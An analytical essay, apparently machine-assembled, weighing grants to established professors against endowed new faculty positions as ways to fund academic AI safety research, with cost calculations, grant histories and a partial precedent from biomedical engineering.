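# Funding AI Safety in Universities: Paying Existing Professors to Change Direction or Creating New Faculty Positions

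## What a research grant and a faculty position each pay for

A donor with a few million dollars who wants universities to do more AI safety research has two main options. The donor can pay existing machine-learning professors, who already have students and reputations, to take up the subject, or pay a university to hire new professors for it. Either way, a professor runs a research group that works on safety, at least for a while, but the options differ in who picks the researcher, when the work starts, and what remains after the money runs out. Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of the two in AI safety. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other sciences and may not apply here.

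AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, deliberate misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Alignment researchers study how to train a system to do what its developers mean. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by looking at its internal activity. Others build tests for dangerous abilities or design ways to supervise systems that nobody can fully trust. Researchers disagree about whether some work, such as a study of why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures, is safety research or ordinary machine learning. A donor who does not settle the definition in advance may therefore fund a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

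### Who pays for a professor's work

American universities generally pay professors for nine months of the year, and that salary already covers research. Iowa State University's *Effort Reporting Requirements* (2023) reproduces the policy of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of science. NSF treats research as one of a professor's normal functions, so its grants don't pay again for research time during the term of appointment. They generally add at most two months' salary a year. *Proposal Formatting* (2026), a guide for applicants from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, still gives the same limit. A private donor can pay for more, such as release from teaching, but the university already pays for most of the professor's time.

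Research money mostly supports people other than professors. IRIS, an institute at the University of Michigan that collects payroll records from member universities, counted 132,779 people supported by research money in 2025, across all fields (*Federal and Non-Federal Research Funding*, 2026). Students made up 42.8 percent of them and faculty 20.5 percent. This is a head count, so a professor who draws one month of summer pay presumably counts as much as a student supported by a grant all year.

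In computing, where most academic machine learning is done, the source of a student's pay depends on the student's job. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* tables for 2025 show that US departments used university funds to pay 99 percent of their teaching assistants but only 40 percent of their research assistants, the doctoral students who work on a professor's projects. Outside grants paid for the rest. The median research assistant's stipend was about $27,000 for nine months. Postdocs (researchers with a doctorate on temporary contracts) cost more, and machine-learning groups need a lot of computing time, which professors also pay for largely from grants.

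A typical computing professor in the US may well spend more outside research money each year than the university pays her in salary. Among US departments with 26 to 50 tenured or tenure-track professors, median research spending from outside sources was $10.8 million in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of computing departments that award doctorates. That is between $217,000 and $417,000 per professor, depending on the department's size. The median full professor in US computing earned $203,943 for nine months, according to the association's *Faculty Salaries*.

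The federal government supplied 55 percent of all university research spending in fiscal 2024, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), and universities put in $30.2 billion of their own. A private donor to AI safety is therefore adding to a system in which one funder already pays faculty salaries and another pays for most of the students.

### Tenure and the choice of subject

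A new assistant professor normally serves several years of probation, after which the university either grants tenure or lets the person go. The standard American reference is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges. It limits probation to seven years. After that, a tenured professor keeps the post until retirement unless the university shows adequate cause for dismissal or faces a genuine financial emergency. The statement has no legal force, but a university is bound by its own rules and contracts and by state law.

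The same statement gives professors "full freedom in research", as long as they do their other duties adequately. A tenured professor of machine learning can therefore start or stop working on AI safety without asking anyone, and neither her dean nor a donor can order her to do either. Professors on probation have the same freedom, but a junior professor who will soon need the votes of senior colleagues has a reason to pick subjects those colleagues respect.

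Tenure protects a professor's salary and her right to choose a subject, but outside funders have a lot of influence over what her students work on. If every student in her group depends on a computer vision grant, she can write a safety paper by herself in the evenings, but she cannot move the group to safety research without finding another funder. A donor who wants to change the direction of an existing lab can provide that funding.

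### Pivot grants, lines, chairs and start-up packages

A pivot grant funds an established professor, usually for one to five years, to work on a subject that is new to them. It pays for students, postdocs and computing, and perhaps some summer salary. The university still pays the professor's regular salary, so the grant looks cheap because the funder covers only the lab costs that the university does not.

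A faculty line is a permanent, budgeted professor's post that a department may fill. It adds a person to the university, and when that person retires or leaves, the department can ordinarily hire again, although it may need approval. In 2019, for example, the provost of the University of Massachusetts Amherst introduced hiring controls that required schools to get approval before advertising even a replacement position.

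An endowed chair is a named professorship funded by an invested gift. The university keeps the capital and spends a small share of the fund each year, called the payout. The chair can be a new job, or it can be a title, with some money attached, for someone the university already employs, so endowing a chair does not always add a professor.

Universities differ on what an endowed "chair" is. Linfield University's *IV.20 Policy on Named, Endowed Distinguised Faculty Positions and Honorifics* reserves the term for a gift large enough to pay for a new position, with a minimum of $2 million, and offers a "distinguished professorship" from $1 million to honour an existing faculty member. The University of Oregon's *Named and Endowed Faculty Positions* also sets the price of a chair at $2 million, but allows it to go to a current professor or help recruit a new one.

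Guidance at UMass Amherst from about 2019 warns deans that even an endowed chair is "an iffy proposition" for creating a new faculty position. A gift of $2.5 million yields $120,000 a year, which leaves about $86,000 for salary after benefits such as health insurance. The total would reach a full professor's pay only if the campus added a matching $120,000 a year, and then only in some departments. Deans should preferably use the smaller professorships, at $1.5 million, to reward and keep someone already on the faculty, for a renewable term of about five years. This makes sense for the university, which keeps a professor whom a rival might hire away, but a donor who expected the gift to add a researcher would be disappointed.

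A start-up package is one-time money a university gives a new professor to set up a research group. Under the University of Arkansas' *Faculty Startups* guidance for engineers, the money typically arrives over three years. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Faculty Startup Funding Guidelines* (2025) add that grants and contracts are expected to take over afterwards. So if a gift pays only for the position, a new safety professor will have a secure salary but will still be applying for the same outside money as everybody else within a few years.

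### What a chair costs in 2026

Recent gifts for professorships vary widely, and neither of the two described here created a post in AI safety. In July 2026 the University of Florida announced a $1 million gift for an endowed chair in constitutional law, which it planned to fill through a national search. A former Penn State student promised $3 million through his estate for a professorship in finance (Cropp, *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI*, 2026). He added $250,000 over five years so that the college could start the professorship during his lifetime, and the college appointed a professor already on its staff.

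In April 2026 the University of Chicago announced a $50 million gift from Rika and Joe Mansueto, which opens a drive to raise nearly $200 million to recruit, retain and support 20 scholars who use AI in their own disciplines. That comes to about $10 million per scholar, but this overstates the cost of a position because the total also covers broader AI-related research and teaching. Some of the 20 may already work at Chicago, since the drive is meant to retain scholars as well as recruit them. When the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper, reported the gift, administrators were still developing a hiring plan, and the university gave no timeline for recruitment.

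The University of Chicago's previous campaign gives a better idea of what it charges for a chair alone. Two other donors, Amy and Richard Wallman, offered to match new commitments of $2.5 million with the same amount, for a total of $5 million a chair. The Chicago Maroon reported that by May 2026 the match was complete and had created 30 endowed professorships. These new endowments did not necessarily add 30 professors to the faculty. *Twenty-six UChicago faculty members receive named, distinguished service professorships in July 2025* (2025) includes Wallman chairs among the honours.

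By contrast, the University of Maryland set out to hire 40 faculty members for an institute on responsible and ethical AI. The university and its partners plan to invest more than $100 million in the institute over ten years.

### What $6 million yields

Suppose that a donor endows a chair in AI safety with $6 million, which is more than the Wallman price, and that the university pays out 4.5 percent a year:

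$6,000,000 × 0.045 = $270,000 a year

A rate of 4.5 percent is a reasonable middle value. NACUBO, the association of American university business officers, found an average spending rate of 4.9 percent in fiscal 2025 among the institutions in its endowment survey. For fiscal 2024, it reported 4.2 percent at public institutions and 5.2 percent at private ones. At those rates, the same gift would provide $252,000 or $312,000 a year. At 4.5 percent, Florida's $1 million gift provides $45,000 a year, so the law school will have to find most of its new scholar's salary elsewhere.

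Whether $270,000 covers a professor depends on the professor's rank and department. If benefits take the same share as in the UMass example, about $193,500 remains for salary. That is well above the 2025 median for an assistant professor in US computing ($131,032) and a little below the median for a full professor. The best-known departments may pay far more. Johns Hopkins University's *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026* advertisement for computer scientists, which was open to all ranks, gave a range of $205,000 to $500,000.

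The endowment's payout of about $270,000 a year does not cover a research group. An assistant professor on the median salary, who costs less than a full professor, takes about $183,000 of it with benefits. The remaining $87,000 would not quite pay for one postdoc on the median salary of $66,504 plus benefits, and it leaves nothing for students or computing. Endowing a full professor, along with the outside money that a professor in a mid-sized department typically spends, would take roughly $11 million to $16 million at the same payout rate. This estimate is rough because it uses one university's benefits rate and a national median, but it makes Chicago's $10 million per scholar look less extravagant.

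If the university already pays the holder's salary, all $270,000 is available for research. Pay for a postdoc and four research assistants would take about $176,000 of it, before benefits, tuition and computing. The donor gets a small group but no additional professor, which is close to what a pivot grant buys, except that the income continues indefinitely.

### Speed, additionality, commitment and persistence

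The choice between a research grant and a new faculty position depends on four questions, the simplest of which is how soon the work can start. An established professor already has a lab and can put students on a new subject within months. To create a new post, a university must raise the money, search for a candidate, and then wait for that person to arrive and build a group. How much this delay matters depends on how soon the donor thinks the research is needed.

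Additionality, the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the gift, can be low under either approach. An established professor may relabel work she would have done anyway, describing it in the funder's terms. If a department was already going to hire in the field, the gift frees its own budget for something else.

Professors who work on safety can commit to it to different degrees. A senior professor with a dozen students and three other grants might give safety one student and an hour a week, or might move the whole lab to it. Someone who chose safety as a career before being hired seems more likely to commit the whole lab, but the job title doesn't guarantee it.

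Neither kind of funding guarantees that the research will persist. When a pivot grant ends, the professor may return to earlier subjects, where the next grant is easier to win. An endowed chair produces income for decades, but its holder, once tenured, can work on anything, and a committee that does not yet exist will choose the next holder.

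## The case for paying established professors to change direction

An established professor of machine learning already has most of what a safety research group needs: a salary, students, some computing power, a say in which students her department admits, and a name that reviewers of papers and grant proposals recognise. A funder who wants her to work on AI safety therefore only has to pay for her change of subject.

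A pivot grant is also a smaller commitment than a new faculty position. If the work disappoints, the funder can decline to renew the grant, whereas a university that gives a safety professor tenure may employ her for thirty years even if her work disappoints.

Supporters also expect a respected professor to draw students and colleagues into safety research. Students choose advisers partly by reputation, and colleagues who would skip a safety paper by a stranger may read one by someone whose work they cite. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* offers a little evidence for this. In its pilot study, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductory safety readings and preferred technical pieces aimed at their own field, which tended to be by other machine-learning researchers. But the sample was small, and researchers who like an article may not change their research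 because of it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began making grants of this kind about ten years ago. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to help Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, so he seems like an ideal professor to recruit to AI safety.

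Russell had already turned to AI safety before the grant, though, and the money let him work on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes him as more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic the funder knew of. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, later rising to roughly $7 million a year.

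The grant was more likely to redirect the people around him than to redirect him. Seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined the proposal as co-investigators or collaborators. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would give the subject a secure place within machine learning. Its staff saw only a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

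One of the seven was Anca Dragan, then an assistant professor at Berkeley. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,450,016 for a four-year project, led by Dragan and her colleague Sergey Levine, on how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each professor would spend about 20 percent of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students, and one purpose of the grant was to encourage top researchers to work on safety. This fits the idea that a prominent professor draws in colleagues, although Dragan may have been interested in safety before the centre existed.

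In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor at Stanford, a $25,000 planning grant so that he could spend time on its application process. His proposal described the problems he wanted to work on, why he thought they mattered and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers reviewed it and recommended funding it, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy then awarded $1,337,600 over four years, starting in July 2017. The grant supported about three graduate students, and Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the work.

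Open Philanthropy left Liang's research agenda open. His initial list included defending models against inputs designed to fool them, verifying that a machine-learning system does what its designers specified, getting models to recognise what they don't know, and stating goals to a system in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, but preferred to keep the options open and keep discussing them. It planned detailed check-ins every six months and informal conversations about once a month.

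Open Philanthropy planned to decide on renewal at the end of the four years, based on the work so far, Liang's next steps, and how well his group had prepared students to enter the field. It renewed the grant with $1.5 million over three years. Longterm Wiki, which collects funders' grant records, dates that award to November 2021 and lists a further $250,000 for an engineer to work on HELM, a set of tests for language models that Liang leads.

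A funder's power to stop a failing project looks weaker in this case than in theory. Open Philanthropy scheduled its renewal decision for the end of year four. It could presumably have stopped funding sooner, but doctoral students need several years of secure support, and an early exit would have left them without it. The funder also thought that if it did not renew the grant, the most likely reason would be that Liang had decided alignment research did not suit him or his students, rather than that the research had failed.

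The grant most clearly intended to change someone's research subject went to Princeton. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years so that two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, could explore moving from optimization algorithms to AI alignment. The grant also covered teaching and developing a course. The students were the ones changing direction, and Open Philanthropy's description of the grant includes no commitment of Hazan's own time.

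| Open Philanthropy grant | Total | Years | Average per year | Graduate students named in the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, Berkeley, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1,111,110 | not stated |
| Liang, Stanford, 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 | $334,400 | about 3 |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley, 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 | $362,504 | 4 |
| Liang, Stanford, 2021 | $1,500,000 | 3 | $500,000 | not stated |
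| Hazan's students, Princeton | $500,000 | 4 | $125,000 | 2 |

The $6 million that would endow a single chair would pay for four grants like Liang's first one, with about $650,000 left over. Those grants would support four established labs and about 12 graduate students for four years, which is the strongest point in their favor. But they would buy little of the professors' own time, since four people at 20 percent each add up to less than one full-time researcher. The grant money would also be gone after four years, whereas the chair would still have its capital.

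Most of what the funder gets is students' work, so a lot depends on how well the professors can supervise it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on an online forum, argues that universities have many more senior researchers than the safety community outside them, which is short of people who can guide and train juniors. A critic quoted alongside it replied that senior researchers won't necessarily have anything useful to say about safety, and that most people doing safety research in universities seem to have advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. That is one person's impression, but the worry is fair for a professor who is new to the subject and spends one day a week on it.

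The assumption that a professor already has enough computing also seems less reliable than it did in 2017. Open Philanthropy has since recommended $2,587,634 over three years solely to buy computing for Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab, nearly twice Liang's entire first grant.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

Open Philanthropy chose professors and negotiated with each one individually, while OpenAI held an open call for applications. In 2023, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to launch the Superalignment Fast Grants, named after its project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The program offered $10 million in total, in awards of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a separate one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing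 and research costs.

Applicants to the call needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on the subject for the first time. It promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or just under 2 percent, according to the University of Virginia. If the full $10 million went to those 50, the average award was $200,000. Yu Meng, an assistant professor at Virginia, received that amount for research on training methods. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Chien-Ju Ho, also an assistant professor, received $133,000 for research on weak human supervision of stronger models. $200,000 would pay a computing postdoc the median salary for about three years, before benefits. That is enough to start a project, but a senior professor with a large group would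 hardly reorganise the lab around it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the 50 were new to safety, and the individual awards don't make this clear. At Oxford, the lead investigator was Philip Torr, who holds a research chair in computer vision and machine learning. He may not have been new to safety, since he referred to "groundbreaking AI Safety efforts" in his group when the university announced the award. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) explains that the money would support a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose research plan formed the core of the proposal. As at Princeton, a student was doing the new work in an established professor's lab.

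The programme's weak point was its funder. In May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and was folding it into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2024). The same week, it became public that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both listed as contributors to the Fast Grants announcement, were leaving. The grants seem to have continued, since Oxford announced its award six months later. But OpenAI does not appear to have held a second round, so a professor who had put students on the subject had no obvious renewal to apply for. Liang, by contrast, knew from the start when his funder would consider renewal and what it would assess.

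OpenAI has continued to pay for outside safety research in other ways. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Six months might be enough to introduce someone to the field but is far too short to support a doctoral student through a thesis.

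### The calls of 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

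New partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average award to the first 60 projects would be £450,000 if they had used all of it, but may well be smaller, because AISI describes the £27 million as the total available for alignment research and planned another round.

AISI gives no count of newcomers either, but it did attract some people from other disciplines, as it wanted to. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs in economics, are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way of training models whose behaviour is easier to predict mathematically. All four are senior academics with reputations in established fields, and the economists especially look like the people supporters of pivot grants hope to bring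 into AI safety. AISI also highlights a third project, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who was already one of the best-known advocates of AI safety.

Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asks for a deeper commitment. Its 2026 call for research on "trustworthy AI" offered one- to three-year grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. Applicants could also request computing. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, the university charges for buildings and administration, at 10 percent, so most of the grant reaches the lab.

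For the larger awards, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are "demonstrably a primary focus" for the lead researcher. A professor offering 20 percent of their time, as Liang did in 2017, would probably struggle to meet that standard. The call lists common reasons for rejection, including vague promises to "explore" a topic and new tests for AI systems with no argument that they measure what they are meant to. Rules like these should make it harder for professors to get money for existing work by adding a paragraph about safety. The call may also favour people already in the field, because reviewers consider whether the team has relevant expertise, and newcomers have less to show. Schmidt Sciences planned to announce its decisions in the summer of 2026.

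Some professors now routinely hear about AI safety funding from their university's fundraising staff. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data-science institute at Ohio State University, describes a March 2026 seminar that covered four Schmidt Sciences funding calls and the programmes of Coefficient Giving. One of the calls offered $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. Ohio State faculty had already won a $500,000 Schmidt award for AI safety and more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving. A seminar like this helps make the subject respectable, although it will also reach professors who are mainly interested in the money.

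The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, is taking a more active approach. Its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, seeks a founding grantmaker who will find the right people and "convince them to start new work". The foundation evidently doesn't think the right people will simply apply, even though it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, which also include medicine and the economic effects of AI. Academic groups are only one of several kinds of recipient it has in mind, and the advertisement devotes more space to starting new organisations.

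### Are enough professors willing?

A pivot grant works only if a capable professor wants to change direction. If few do, a larger budget will mostly go to people who relabel their existing research, and the funder would do better to pay for new faculty who have already chosen safety.

Many machine-learning researchers are broadly sympathetic to AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of these researchers, found that 68 percent thought their field should give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, to include making systems "more robust", and the paper notes that the two surveys' different definitions may explain some of the increase.

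*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is much easier than reorganising a lab. In the same survey, 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Many of the academics would also have a lot to learn. Thirty percent had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. Sixty-three percent knew equally little about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, which was one of the main topics in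 OpenAI's call. A small planning grant like Liang's makes sense for these academics because they need time to read before they can write a sensible proposal.

Interviews by the researcher Vael Gates offer more direct evidence of who would do the work. In February and March 2022, Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the risks of advanced AI. Answers about working on alignment were recorded for 55 of them, and 13 were potentially interested. That is 24 percent of the 55, or 13 percent of all 97 if nobody else was interested. Even the lower figure may be too high for the field at large. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the researchers invited had agreed to an interview, which favoured friendly people with time to spare. But the interviews predate ChatGPT, and interest may have grown considerably since.

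People's stated interest was also a poor guide to what they did. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, notes that 15 percent of those who answered a follow-up some months later said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of them had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Two results from the same analysis are encouraging for a funder who wants prominent professors to change direction. Academics were somewhat more interested in doing alignment research than people in industry were, and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments about risk. The second result is a moderate correlation among 67 people (0.37 in absolute value), and Gates did not correct for testing many such relationships, so it could be partly due to chance.

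The number of applications is the strongest evidence against a shortage of willing people. AISI did not fund 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, all of which its staff had already checked for relevance, feasibility and the ability of the team. Some must have failed on closer inspection, but AISI could probably have found a few more good projects with more money. OpenAI turned down 2,650 proposals, but that total is weak evidence of how many established academics want to move, because many presumably deserved rejection and the call was also open to nonprofits and individuals.

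So the objection is wrong about small projects, which attract far more applicants than funders support. It is much stronger when the donor wants an established professor to make safety her main subject. Levine, Dragan and Liang each offered about a fifth of their time, and no published figures show how many professors would offer most of theirs.

Money can remove some of the obstacles. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that academic work can feel less relevant without access to them. Grants that include computing and model access, like those offered in the Schmidt call, at least partly address this problem.

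The professors' own interests are harder to overcome. Gates found that researchers who considered alignment work wanted concrete problems close to what they already did. A donor who offers such problems will attract more professors but may change their research little. If the donor insists on a bigger move, fewer professors will probably accept, and the papers of those who do may suffer from the pivot penalty, the drop in impact that tends to follow when researchers move far from their earlier work. Bergemann and Morris may avoid some of that penalty because they are applying methods they know well to a problem that is new to them.

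## The case for paying for new faculty positions

When a university creates a post in AI safety, it can hire someone who has already chosen the subject, so the donor does not have to persuade anyone to change direction. The new professor may spend decades training students, teaching courses and helping to choose the department's next hires. The donor also decides only once, whereas someone funding an existing professor's move into AI safety has to decide every few years whether to renew the grant.

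Public arguments for academic safety research seem to mention faculty jobs mostly in passing, so a defender of new positions has to piece the case together. For example, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that universities would do a growing share of safety research and asked how the field should prepare, but did not propose paying for professors.

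### What a safety professor adds to a department

Levine, Dragan and Liang each offered about a fifth of their time in return for their grants. A professor whose thesis and job application were about safety has no earlier research programme to keep up, so she can spend all her research time on safety, and most of her students will probably work on it too.

A new assistant professor is also less experienced than an established professor. She may never have supervised a doctoral student, and she needs publications to win tenure. One commenter on the Amsterdam student's post argued that serious AI conferences seldom accept a paper unless it shows that a method works or uses theory to explain something researchers have already observed. The commenter therefore expected academic safety research to lean towards near-term problems, but admitted having little data. If this is right, professors who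 don't yet have tenure will be under the most pressure to work on near-term problems.

A safety professor can teach a course on the subject every year and reach many more students than those in her own group. Existing faculty can teach one too. At Amsterdam, the student reported, one faculty member already wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight, and four others were starting to read about the risk of human extinction from AI. But a course that depends on one person's side interest may disappear when that person gets busy, while a department with a safety professor can put it in the regular timetable.

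A new safety professor's influence on hiring is harder to judge. She has one vote in a department of 40, but her colleagues may give her opinion extra weight when an applicant works on safety and none of them can assess the research. Her presence may also make hiring another safety researcher seem less unusual.

The Amsterdam student thought a PhD might become more worthwhile now that graduates could more easily pursue alignment careers in academia. Paying for faculty posts would strengthen that incentive, but a single post would hardly change a student's plans. Students are more likely to respond to a steady number of openings each year, which would require several donors or one very large donor.

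Endowing a position takes only one decision, which saves the funder a lot of work. Supporting a professor for 25 years with four-year grants would take an initial award and six renewals, each with a fresh assessment. Avoiding those renewals is attractive to a funder with plenty of money but few staff. However, it also removes six chances to correct a mistake, such as backing someone who later leaves or changes subject.

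### Twenty PhDs by year 25

The long-term case depends mainly on students. Suppose that a new professor takes on her first doctoral student in year one, the student graduates at the end of year six, and one more graduates every year after that. By the end of year 25 she has trained

25 − 5 = 20 PhDs

To keep up this pace, she needs about six students at a time. At the median stipend of $27,000 for nine months, their stipends total about $162,000 a year, before tuition and benefits. A $6 million endowment leaves only about $87,000 a year after it pays an assistant professor's salary, so she will need outside grants to train 20 people.

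Those graduates add to safety research only if they stay in it. If 5 percent stayed, that would be one person, enough to replace the professor when she retires, while if half stayed, the field would gain ten researchers.

The same $6 million, spent on four pivot grants, would support about 12 students for four years. The new professor's total passes 12 only in year 18. By year 25 it reaches 20, and she has trained more researchers who remain in safety if her graduates stay at more than three-fifths the rate of the grant-funded students. If half of the grant-funded students stayed, for example, more than 30 percent of hers would have to, though both rates are guesses.

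This comparison favours the new professor in one respect, because the pivot grants pay for students and the endowment mostly doesn't. On the other hand, four years is usually too short for a PhD, so some of the 12 grant-funded students would need more money to finish. A professor known for safety may also attract applicants who already care about it. They are more likely to stay in the field, but many would have found another safety adviser if she hadn't been hired.

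The total rises considerably if some of her students become professors. If her first graduate spends two years as a postdoc, starts a faculty job in year nine and trains students at the same pace, that person will produce 12 PhDs by year 25, bringing the total to 32. But somebody has to pay for the second professor's job too. A professor who trains 20 graduates eventually vacates only one job, so her success as a trainer depends heavily on how many safety jobs exist in companies, nonprofits, government and other departments.

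An established professor who takes up safety permanently can train as many students as a new one and start sooner. The training of students is therefore a reason to prefer a new position only if the new professor is more likely than the established one to stay with the subject.

### Gifts for AI professors in 2025 and 2026

American universities are creating many AI positions, but most of the recent gifts funding them are for AI in general. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announces a gift explicitly for AI safety, US$700,000 from Good Ventures to let Geoffrey Hinton attend events and speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Hinton, an emeritus professor, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks. The gift may well be a good use of the money, but it doesn't create a new faculty position.

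Roger Grosse, one of Hinton's Toronto colleagues, is closer to what a donor funding a safety chair would want. He is an associate professor of computer science who traces unexpected AI behaviour back to the data that caused it. He holds the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, so a chair can evidently support a safety researcher without mentioning safety in its title. He also divides his time between Toronto and the alignment team at Anthropic, an AI company, so even a committed safety professor may not be on campus full time.

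Harvey Mudd College is hiring for a new endowed professorship in artificial intelligence. According to the college's *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship*, the holder will help students build AI systems and test them for robustness, reliability and energy efficiency, and will lead teams of juniors and seniors on technical projects for companies and nonprofits. Some of this overlaps with safety, but it is a general AI post. The calculation of 20 PhDs does not apply because Harvey Mudd teaches undergraduates, though its graduates might go on to do safety PhDs elsewhere.

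Georgetown University's new chair is also for AI in general, with an emphasis on ethics. The Hoya's *A $13.7 Million Gift Creates Endowed Chair in Computer Science* reports that the university planned to launch it in fall 2026. The $13.7 million gift is within the $11 million to $16 million that a full professor and a typical research group would require.

The largest recent gift went to Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the best computer science schools in the world. In September 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026) announced $500 million for the school. This appears to be part of a $3 billion donation from the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin. Boston 25 News' *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon* (2026) reports that $2 billion will build a campus in Miami and that the university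 will split the rest evenly between computer science and other projects in Pittsburgh. The university's summary of the $500 million gift mentions "emerging global challenges" but not safety, so it is unclear whether any of the money will pay for safety faculty. A tenth of the $500 million would endow eight chairs at $6 million each.

According to Observer, the University of Wisconsin–Madison plans to add 50 faculty positions through a new college of computing and AI, which donors have supported with $100 million. The college's priorities include trust, fairness and privacy. Bowdoin College is using $50 million from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings for ten positions in subjects from computer science to anthropology. The University of Southern California received $200 million, partly to recruit AI faculty, but the Los Angeles Times' *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member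 aims to transform* (2026) reports that the university's president would not say how many. He wants scholars who can apply AI to medicine, national security, business and entertainment, as well as people who develop it.

A safety researcher could apply for many of these jobs. Wisconsin alone has 50 openings, so a donor who endows one safety chair adds little to the total number of AI professors. The chair is useful mainly if it gets the university to hire in a subject it would otherwise have passed over.

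### The Whitaker Foundation and biomedical engineering

Biomedical engineering is an encouraging precedent for building a subject inside universities. Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made his fortune in electrical connectors, began as many donors do, by endowing a professorship at MIT in 1967. He died in 1975, and his will provided for a foundation. It started with a bequest of $131 million from Whitaker and his wife and eventually put more than $700 million into biomedical engineering, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*.

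The field badly needed a funder. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering in them because it thought they belonged at the NSF, while the NSF thought engineering proposals with a lot of medicine belonged at the NIH. Most universities opposed mixing the disciplines.

In the early 1990s the foundation decided to spend all its money and close. During that decade's stock boom it gave away as much as $60 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006). Over its last 15 years it gave $275 million to young researchers. It also offered universities money to hire faculty, funded new courses and internships, and helped pay for 13 buildings. It required universities to match its grants, or come close, because it hoped they would continue the work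 after it closed.

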